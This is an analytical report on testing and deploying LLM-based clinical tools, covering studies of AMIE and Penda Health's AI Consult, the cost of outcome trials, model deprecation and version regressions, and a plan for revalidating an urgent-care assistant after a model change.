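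Hippocratic AI tested its own product, as its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), describes. The clinicians testing it also explain symptoms more clearly than most patients do, and they can report only the errors they notice. The company still needed live use to find out more, and says it drew on over 1.85 million patient calls, as well as the test calls, to build the fourth version. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), also from the company, lists what makes real calls harder: poor audio, patients who hint at what they want, and patients who switch languages partway through.

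### AMIE: from actors to 100 patients

Google first tested its medical LLM, AMIE, in simulated consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE diagnosed at least as well as primary care doctors, but the doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to communicate by typing. In 2025, researchers from Google and a Boston hospital tested it with adults who had booked urgent-care appointments. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, released in March 2026, reports the results.

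The team started with ten patients, paused to read every transcript, and then continued until 100 patients had completed a chat. Each patient typed to AMIE up to five days before their appointment while a physician watched through screen sharing. The physician had to stop any chat that met set criteria, such as that it could lead to clinical harm, but none of the 100 chats did.

The true rate of such chats could still be as high as 3% by the rule above. The team switched to a faster underlying model halfway through because replies had become slow, so the limit for each model separately is about 6%. The number of stops also leaves out smaller problems. In three cases, the physician spoke to the patient to rule out an emergency, explain when to seek emergency care, or correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

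The clinic study revealed problems that tests with actors had not. Of the 114 patients who started, two had a different reason for their visit on the clinic's records but wanted help with a pregnancy or mental health problem, which the study excluded. Another five could not finish because the system failed. In 16 of 60 survey responses, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's summary before the appointment. The patients also trusted AMIE less than the actors had. Fewer than half of the patients felt that it was honest or that it would keep their information confidential.

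AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. Reviewers who didn't know which treatment plans were AMIE's rated them about as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patients and had AMIE's transcript. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether patients were better off with it.

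The AMIE study also provides little evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) criticises the field for testing LLMs on patients selected by researchers rather than on frightened people who can only partly explain what is wrong. That criticism is fair here. A maker could cite AMIE's results to support letting an LLM take a history before a visit, but not to support letting the urgent-care assistant decide who needs an ambulance.

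### AI Consult: a small audit that found no harm

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. In February 2024, Penda gave them AI Consult, an LLM-based tool that commented on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. By July, it was using GPT-4o.

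Penda's quality team then checked 100 randomly chosen cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team could score 99 of them and rated no output as unsafe. This result gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further.

A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. Trained physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the clinician's final notes reflected the bad advice. In another 118 visits, the tool had reduced a risk in the clinician's first notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

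The reviewers and their criteria must have contributed to the difference, because the size of the first audit can't explain it. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the same standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The physicians classed only 37 of the 115 recommendations as major safety concerns, and one physician accounted for ten of those. Many of the 37 were judgement calls, such as failing to object to a poor treatment that the clinician had already chosen. If the first audit counted only major concerns, and these occurred in 2.5% of outputs, it had about an 8% chance of finding none. A maker therefore needs to define harm before it calculates a sample size, and people outside the company should do some of the judging.

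### AI Consult: what a larger release revealed

Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. Penda redesigned it to check the notes automatically. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

Testing before launch exposed several faults. Dismissing one red alert could set off another, and the tool prompted for more detailed histories than the clinics normally take. Some advice arrived after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was awkward to act on, so Penda made the tool respond earlier.

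From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study of nearly 40,000 visits. For the other clinicians, it ran in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden. Live use soon showed that the tool replied too late when many clinicians used it at once, a fault the earlier tests had missed. Some clinicians also wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

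Even when the alerts worked, clinicians often didn't act on them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other. An accuracy test could not have shown that the tool needed this much support from managers.

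Independent physicians rated 5,666 visits from the study without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, after the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These benefits are large if real, but the physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

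Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 24,000 answers per group, even before allowing for clustering, and the study had fewer than 8,000.

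Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. Of those who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients were probably satisfied because they had been given a drug, whether or not they needed it.

### The randomised trial

A smaller trial, designed mainly to measure patients' health, followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The University of Birmingham describes it as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes (*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*).

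The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the other.

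NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily conclude that a smaller share of patients in the AI group had a failure, but the unadjusted share was slightly higher in that group.

Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and, as in the earlier study, gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be better writing rather than better care. In the trial, fewer errors in the records did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health within two weeks, which is a reason for caution about the earlier study's results.

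The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, with a design effect of 1.5. A halving was optimistic for a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore, at clinics that already audited their care. They estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

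The researchers considered extending the trial to look at such serious events but decided against it because it would have needed more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for the trial's sponsor, PATH, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years, and the maker might replace the model several times in that time.

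### The price of more evidence

Running AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, or roughly $190 for the whole AI group. Most of the expense in such a trial is paying people to obtain consent, phone each patient twice and judge the outcomes. If this work cost $30 per patient, the trial would have cost about $290,000, and one with 139,000 patients would cost $4.2 million.

A large company could absorb the trial's $4.2 million cost more easily than a small one. Spread over ten million patients, the cost is 42 cents each, but a start-up with 10,000 patients would have to recover $420 from each. Requiring every maker to run an outcome trial of this size would leave the market to the largest companies. Several small makers with similar products could share a trial and its control group, but each would still need enough patients of its own to show that its version was safe.

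Searching for faults is much cheaper than proving a benefit. Penda and its software supplier, for example, offer outsiders a demonstration copy of the system for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A university team could run thousands of difficult cases through it without involving any patients.

Extensive testing of low-risk tools wastes money that could go towards testing riskier ones. Suppose a clinic's LLM writes 20,000 appointment reminders a year and gets the time wrong in 1% of them. If each mistake wastes a $40 appointment, the errors cost $8,000 a year. A $30,000 study that led to half as many errors would take seven and a half years to pay for itself. The clinic would do better to check a few hundred reminders and have ordinary software fill in the appointment times.

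The same arithmetic applies to a law firm that wants to know how often an LLM overlooks a break clause in a lease. If a solicitor who charges £200 an hour takes half an hour to check each lease, checking 3,000 leases would cost £300,000. For £30,000, the firm could check 300 and, if it found no mistakes, put an upper bound of 1% on the rate. A bank can check its savings assistant's statements about fees more cheaply, but it may wait years to learn whether customers chose suitable investments.

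### Harm avoided by waiting and benefit lost

Two deaths during Penda's 2025 study of AI Consult show how both delaying a tool and releasing it too early can harm patients. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. AI Consult had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but it was in shadow mode, so the clinician never saw them. Earlier access to the tool might have helped this patient. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A better-tested display might have helped the infant.

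Suppose a group of clinics plans to use the first version of AI Consult in 10,000 visits a month, and its managers are considering a six-month delay for more testing. At the rates in the review of 1,469 visits, using the tool in the 60,000 visits over those six months would reduce a risk in roughly 4,820 and lead to harmful advice in the final notes of roughly 2,740.

If the average harm is as serious as the average benefit, waiting means losing the equivalent of 2,080 improved visits. The result changes if the harms are worse.

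| How serious the average harm is compared with the average benefit | Benefit lost by waiting | Harm avoided by waiting, in the same units | Better choice for these six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally serious | 4,820 | 2,740 | Release |
| 1.76 times as serious | 4,820 | 4,820 | Neither |
| Three times as serious | 4,820 | 8,210 | Wait |

The decision therefore depends on how serious the harms are assumed to be relative to the benefits. One missed heart attack could outweigh hundreds of corrected doses of an allergy drug, so managers can't decide from the number of visits alone. They would need the same physicians to rate the harms and benefits on one scale.

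Waiting could also lead to a safer product. Suppose the tests allowed the maker to fix a fault that nobody would have found otherwise, and this halved the harmful advice. The clinics would avoid about 228 harmful visits a month after the launch. If harms and benefits are equally serious, that would make up for the delay in about nine months. But if close monitoring would have led to the same correction during those six months, the benefit of waiting would be much smaller.

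### Which harms to look for before and after release

Makers should look for frequent errors before release, since a few hundred varied cases will usually reveal anything that goes wrong more than once in 100. They should also look for severe harms they can foresee, however rare these are among ordinary patients. Learning from a death that the urgent-care assistant misses ectopic pregnancies would be inexcusable when 30 written cases would probably have shown it. Makers could also find before release some of the faults that Penda found only in live use. For example, engineers could have simulated 100 clinicians using the tool at once and discovered that its replies were too slow.

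Affordable testing before release cannot detect some other harms. These include small changes in patients' health, harms from rare combinations of circumstances that nobody has thought of, and effects that develop slowly, such as clinicians losing skills they no longer practise. The maker can look for these harms only while people use the product, and it needs a comparison group, such as clinics still waiting for the assistant, to recognise most of them.

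To decide how much testing to require before release, regulators would need to know when makers discovered each serious fault and whether an earlier test could have found it. Makers could report this for every product, along with the number of patients each fault had reached. If most serious faults could be found with a few thousand well-chosen cases, regulators should require those cases before release. If most appeared only after 50,000 patients had used a product, a longer trial of 1,000 patients would achieve little, and regulators should focus more on limiting the first release and monitoring it closely.

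## Does the evidence still hold after the model changes?

The AI Consult researchers decided against a larger trial, and few commercial LLMs would have stayed available for the whole of it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put a model's usual lifetime at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

### Who decides on a change

An application maker chooses when to reword its prompt, add a document or redesign the screen, so it can test the change first and drop it if the results are poor. But it may skip the test when an edit looks minor. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, had two models answer 30 questions from supplied documents and cite those documents. Adding general rules to the prompt cut one model's passing answers from 26 to 9, although stricter format instructions improved results on a different task. Both models were small and old. A current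 model might lose much less, but the maker would have to run the test to find out.

The developer decides when to replace or retire the LLM and can change the settings that makers rely on. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the newest version of the company's software interface has, since October 2026, rejected any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. A maker that kept the temperature low to make its advice more consistent must now find and test another method.

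Some model updates arrive unannounced, and *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) warns that clinics often can't reliably detect them. It proposes a check similar to the nightly benchmark that Innolitics proposed, but modeled on the control samples that hospital laboratories run to check their equipment.

Patients' habits change without anyone planning it. For example, they may start pasting in another chatbot's diagnosis instead of describing their symptoms. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, suggests keeping local changes separate from a vendor's updates because they may need different monitoring. The assistant's maker should rerun its old test cases after an update, but it needs new ones if patients have started writing differently.

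Published evidence also goes out of date. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review of LLMs in mental health for pooling studies of "GPT-4", a name that covered several versions with different behaviour. A clinic that cites such a review may be relying on results for a model it can't buy.

### What an upgrade does to the answers

The best recent measurements come from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026). They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the rate of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

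| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions that got better | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
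| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In Xu and Wu's tests, every upgrade made some answers worse, even when the average rose. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed these declines. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models found neither trivial nor impossible, so fewer answers would change on an easy task. None of the questions were medical cases.

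The drop in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol shrank to almost nothing (0.04 points) when the scoring ignored surface differences in format. A patient reading a reply might never notice these differences, but they could matter a great deal in an application whose code reads the model's output, since a program written to read "115" may not accept "about 115".

Evidence from medicine is thinner and mixed. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, report stable performance on China's medical licensing exam after upgrades to DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, researchers gave three chatbots the same 12 scenarios about a year apart. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought answers closer to the guidelines, while others took them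 further away. These findings are compatible because gains and losses on individual cases can cancel out in an exam score.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's confidence, that would save makers work by predicting which cases would get worse. It found none that worked across tasks and updates. Going back to the old model can also lose correct judgements. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. With one of the prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

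A good application layer can make performance depend less on the underlying model. Four different models performed about equally well inside Limbic's, for example. But the effect of a model change may not disappear entirely, so the application still needs to be tested after an upgrade.

### Fixing a version, and how long that lasts

Many model developers let an application maker request a dated version of a model, so that a new release doesn't automatically replace it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends that hospitals freeze the version and re-evaluate before any upgrade, because newer models did better on average but not reliably. Freezing works until the model developer shuts the version down. An application maker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but may have to accept a weaker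 model and take over its security and maintenance.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, three months for specialised variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. Notice may be shorter if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. An earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations* put the general minimum at six months. Application makers that access a model through another company may get less notice. DigitalOcean, a hosting platform, gives 14 days, although it may adjust this for models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

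Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that had moved away from retired models, and estimated that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Among projects with 60 to 114 days' notice from Anthropic, 89% were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. Moving off that service also required developers to rewrite more code, which may have encouraged them to plan. Many late projects reported no breakdown, and some may not have been in active use. A medical company should do better than the average open-source project, but Kim found no sign that popular projects, or ones that had been through a retirement before, were late less often.

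Some failures were silent. One dog-breed app answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared, because its code turned the error into a default answer. An urgent-care assistant that defaulted to "see a doctor this week" would also appear to work. When its model fails, the assistant should instead tell patients that it is unavailable and give them the nurse line and the emergency number.

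A maker can negotiate better terms than the published ones. It should ask for at least six months' notice, a period when both versions run, and warning of changes to safety filters as well as to the model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A small maker probably can't get all of this, but it can choose a model based on how long it will stay available. Anthropic, for instance, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available until at least 9 November 2027, so a maker that adopts it now has about 11 months before it needs a successor.

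### Testing the replacement

The FDA's discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, suggests that makers could have a modified device "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". Comparing each new version only with the previous one would let performance decline gradually. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could take the assistant from recognising 99% of emergencies to 94%. The original pass mark of 97% prevents this, but on its own it would let a single update lose two points. The maker needs to compare each new version with both the previous version and the pass mark, and should separately check it on every emergency that the old version handled correctly.

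The scoring has to stay constant too. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, researchers ran GPT-4 on three dates between 2023 and 2025 to judge patients' outcomes, and its agreement, sensitivity and specificity differed significantly between dates. If an LLM judge scores an assistant's replies, an update to the judge may change the score even if the assistant stays the same. The assistant's maker can check for this by having the updated judge rescore the old replies.

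While both versions are available, the maker can run the new one on the same live messages without sending patients its replies. Suppose 3,800 patients use the assistant in two weeks and the versions recommend different actions in 5% of first replies. Clinicians then read only those 190 pairs of replies, which takes about 16 hours at five minutes a pair. They won't find errors that both versions make, but those errors were there before the update.

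Law firms and banks can reuse their tests in the same way. A firm that paid £30,000 to check an LLM's reading of 300 leases already has the correct answers, so after an update it needs a solicitor only where the new output differs from them. The firm needs its clients' permission to keep using the leases, and the vendor must tell it when the model changes. A bank can rerun its 500 conversations that end in a request for investment advice.

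A maker should also decide in advance which changes send a product back to patients. The rules below are one possibility for the assistant.

| Change | What the maker repeats |
|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt, or a new guideline | The whole benchmark |
| New model | The benchmark, past messages, shadow comparison, actors and a short supervised release |
| New model that asks clearly different questions or sends a different share of patients to hospital | All of those, and the prospective study |
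| New users, such as children, or a new purpose | Every stage |

Monitoring can also trigger a new trial when nobody has knowingly changed anything. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends that results from daily use determine when a formal re-evaluation is due.

### UpDoc's plan for changes agreed in advance

When the FDA authorises a device, it can also accept the maker's predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker can then release the changes listed in the plan without a new submission, once they pass the plan's tests.

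UpDoc, the insulin app in which fixed code computes the dose, has such a plan. The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of permitted change but lists five:

- Default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for blood sugar
- References to insulin products, including newly approved ones
- Additional dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates
- The interface, including new languages
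- New ways to enter data, such as importing it from Apple HealthKit

Every change must pass all automated software tests. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and no unit conversion may be wrong. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and no change may alter the core clinical decision-making. A new dosing feature comes close to altering it, so whether the feature is allowed depends on what the company counts as "core".

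Requiring a 100% pass rate makes sense for fixed code, because a program that computes a dose correctly today will compute the same dose tomorrow, and a failed test means that an engineer has broken something. An LLM that handles each of 500 cases correctly 99% of the time would pass all 500 in fewer than one attempt in 100 (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). Its maker could meet the requirement only by choosing easy cases or by repeating the test until it passed. A test plan for an LLM therefore needs error limits, separate limits for dangerous mistakes and a fixed number of runs.

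The maker of a fixed program can also describe a change before making it, but nobody knows in advance how next year's LLM will differ from this year's. None of the categories listed for UpDoc covers replacing its language model, so the company would have to assess separately whether a replacement needed a new submission. Even a permitted change could affect the conversation. For example, the plan allows the app to display Spanish. If UpDoc also let patients talk to the LLM in Spanish, the software tests could confirm that the menus worked without showing whether the model interpreted a blood sugar reading correctly. King's tobacco chatbot did far worse in Spanish than in English, so conversations in Spanish would need their own test.

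The FDA has not decided how to treat updates by a model's developer. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks in its discussion paper how makers should detect and evaluate these updates, and considers responses ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Covington adds that the agency wants comments on contracts and technical controls. A PCCP could commit the maker to a set of tests for any model swap, instead of describing the new model. That would be reasonable for a tool whose errors a clinician can easily spot. For the urgent-care assistant, the FDA should at least receive the test results before the switch.

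### Trials that continue through updates

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, argue that keeping an LLM unchanged during a trial suits neither the technology nor the hospital using it. In the "dynamic deployment" they propose, researchers test the whole system, including its users, its interface and the method for updating it. The hospital can retrain the model, change the prompt or switch to another vendor's LLM during the trial while researchers keep measuring patients' outcomes, comparing them with a control group if possible.

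Their precedent is the adaptive drug trial, in which researchers use results from earlier patients to decide how to assign later ones to treatments. Medical researchers have used such designs for more than 30 years. But these trials assign patients to known treatments, whereas a model update can amount to an untested one, which weakens the comparison.

An average over several versions can also mislead. Suppose that in a trial of the assistant, 4% of the control group get emergency care too late. Three successive versions, each used by the same number of patients, have rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. The average is 4%, so the trial would show no effect, even though the third version, now on sale, is harmful. Researchers should therefore report results for each version separately, enroll enough patients to test each one, and keep a control group throughout the trial.

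*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that an update could put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. It describes a cycle in which researchers analyse interim results, update the algorithm and validate it again. With this revalidation, dynamic deployment becomes a form of staged testing. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics and in systems that work without human oversight. The urgent-care assistant would lack that oversight unless a nurse approved its replies.

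### Whether rapid change makes staged testing pointless

Much of what a trial reveals isn't about the model, so the trial can still be useful after the model changes. Penda's clinicians, for example, would probably have needed coaching to act on AI Consult's alerts whichever LLM produced them. Critics of staged testing can argue that if a trial takes 18 months and the model lasts 12, the maker pays for evidence about a product that nobody uses. This is a good argument against repeating every stage for every version.

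The other reply is that evidence can cover the maker's process for changing the product. The maker would then have to prove to a regulator that its checks reliably stop bad versions. It could make ten deliberately worse versions of the assistant, for instance by deleting a guideline or substituting a weaker model, and have staff run the normal checks without knowing which versions these are. If three got through, the process would be too unreliable to replace a trial.

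The process must also measure something that matters to patients. In the AI Consult trial, physicians' ratings improved, but patients' health did not clearly improve. A maker that approved each update on such ratings alone could release better-scoring versions for years without helping anyone. At least one version therefore has to go through an outcome trial, and the maker should run another when the product has changed so much that the old result no longer applies.

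### Sixty days to replace the assistant's model

Suppose the urgent-care assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.5. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 instead, so the assistant's maker has 60 days to change models.

| Days | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Adapt the prompt to Opus 5.5 and to one alternative | A prompt written for the old model may not suit the new one |
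| 8–14 | Rerun the 500 written cases and 2,000 past messages | Nobody can predict which answers will get worse |
| 15–28 | Run the old and new versions side by side on live messages | This is possible only before the shutdown |
| 22–35 | Hold 300 conversations with actors | The new model may ask different questions |
| 36–50 | Release it to 500 patients, with a nurse approving every reply | Real patients may respond differently |
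| 51–60 | Switch the clinics over one at a time, or close the assistant | A late fault then reaches fewer people |

The schedule is tight, and the actors would be working over Christmas. A company with several products would find it harder to meet. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products that is forced to change models about once a year and finds manual re-evaluation too expensive in the time available. The assistant's maker can keep to the schedule only if its test cases, scoring rules and contracts with actors are ready before the notice arrives.

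Suppose 200 of the 500 written cases are emergencies and each is run five times, giving 1,000 replies. The old version sent patients to emergency care in 985 replies and the new one in 980, so both pass the 97% mark. But one case describes a woman with nausea and an aching jaw who is having a heart attack. The old version got it right in all five runs, while in four of its five runs the new one tells her to see a doctor this week. Five runs are too few to rule out chance, so the testers repeat the case 50 times and write ten similar ones. If the error persists, the maker changes the prompt and runs the whole benchmark again.

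The shadow comparison can't replace these written cases. About 76 of the 3,800 patients in those two weeks would have an emergency, and even if the new version recognised all 76, its true miss rate could still be about 4%.

The maker can't repeat the prospective study in time, because enrolling the earlier example's 10,600 patients per group would alone take about 11 weeks at clinics that see 100,000 patients a year. If the new version asks similar questions and sends a similar share of patients to hospital, the maker can reasonably rely on the old study for the switch. It should still keep some clinics on the nurse chat alone and continue comparing delays in emergency care, separating out the new version's results.

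If the new version hasn't passed by day 50, the clinics should shut down the assistant when the old model is retired and send patients to the nurses. The nurses would then have about 270 extra patients to answer each day, so the clinics need to have kept enough nurses to do this.
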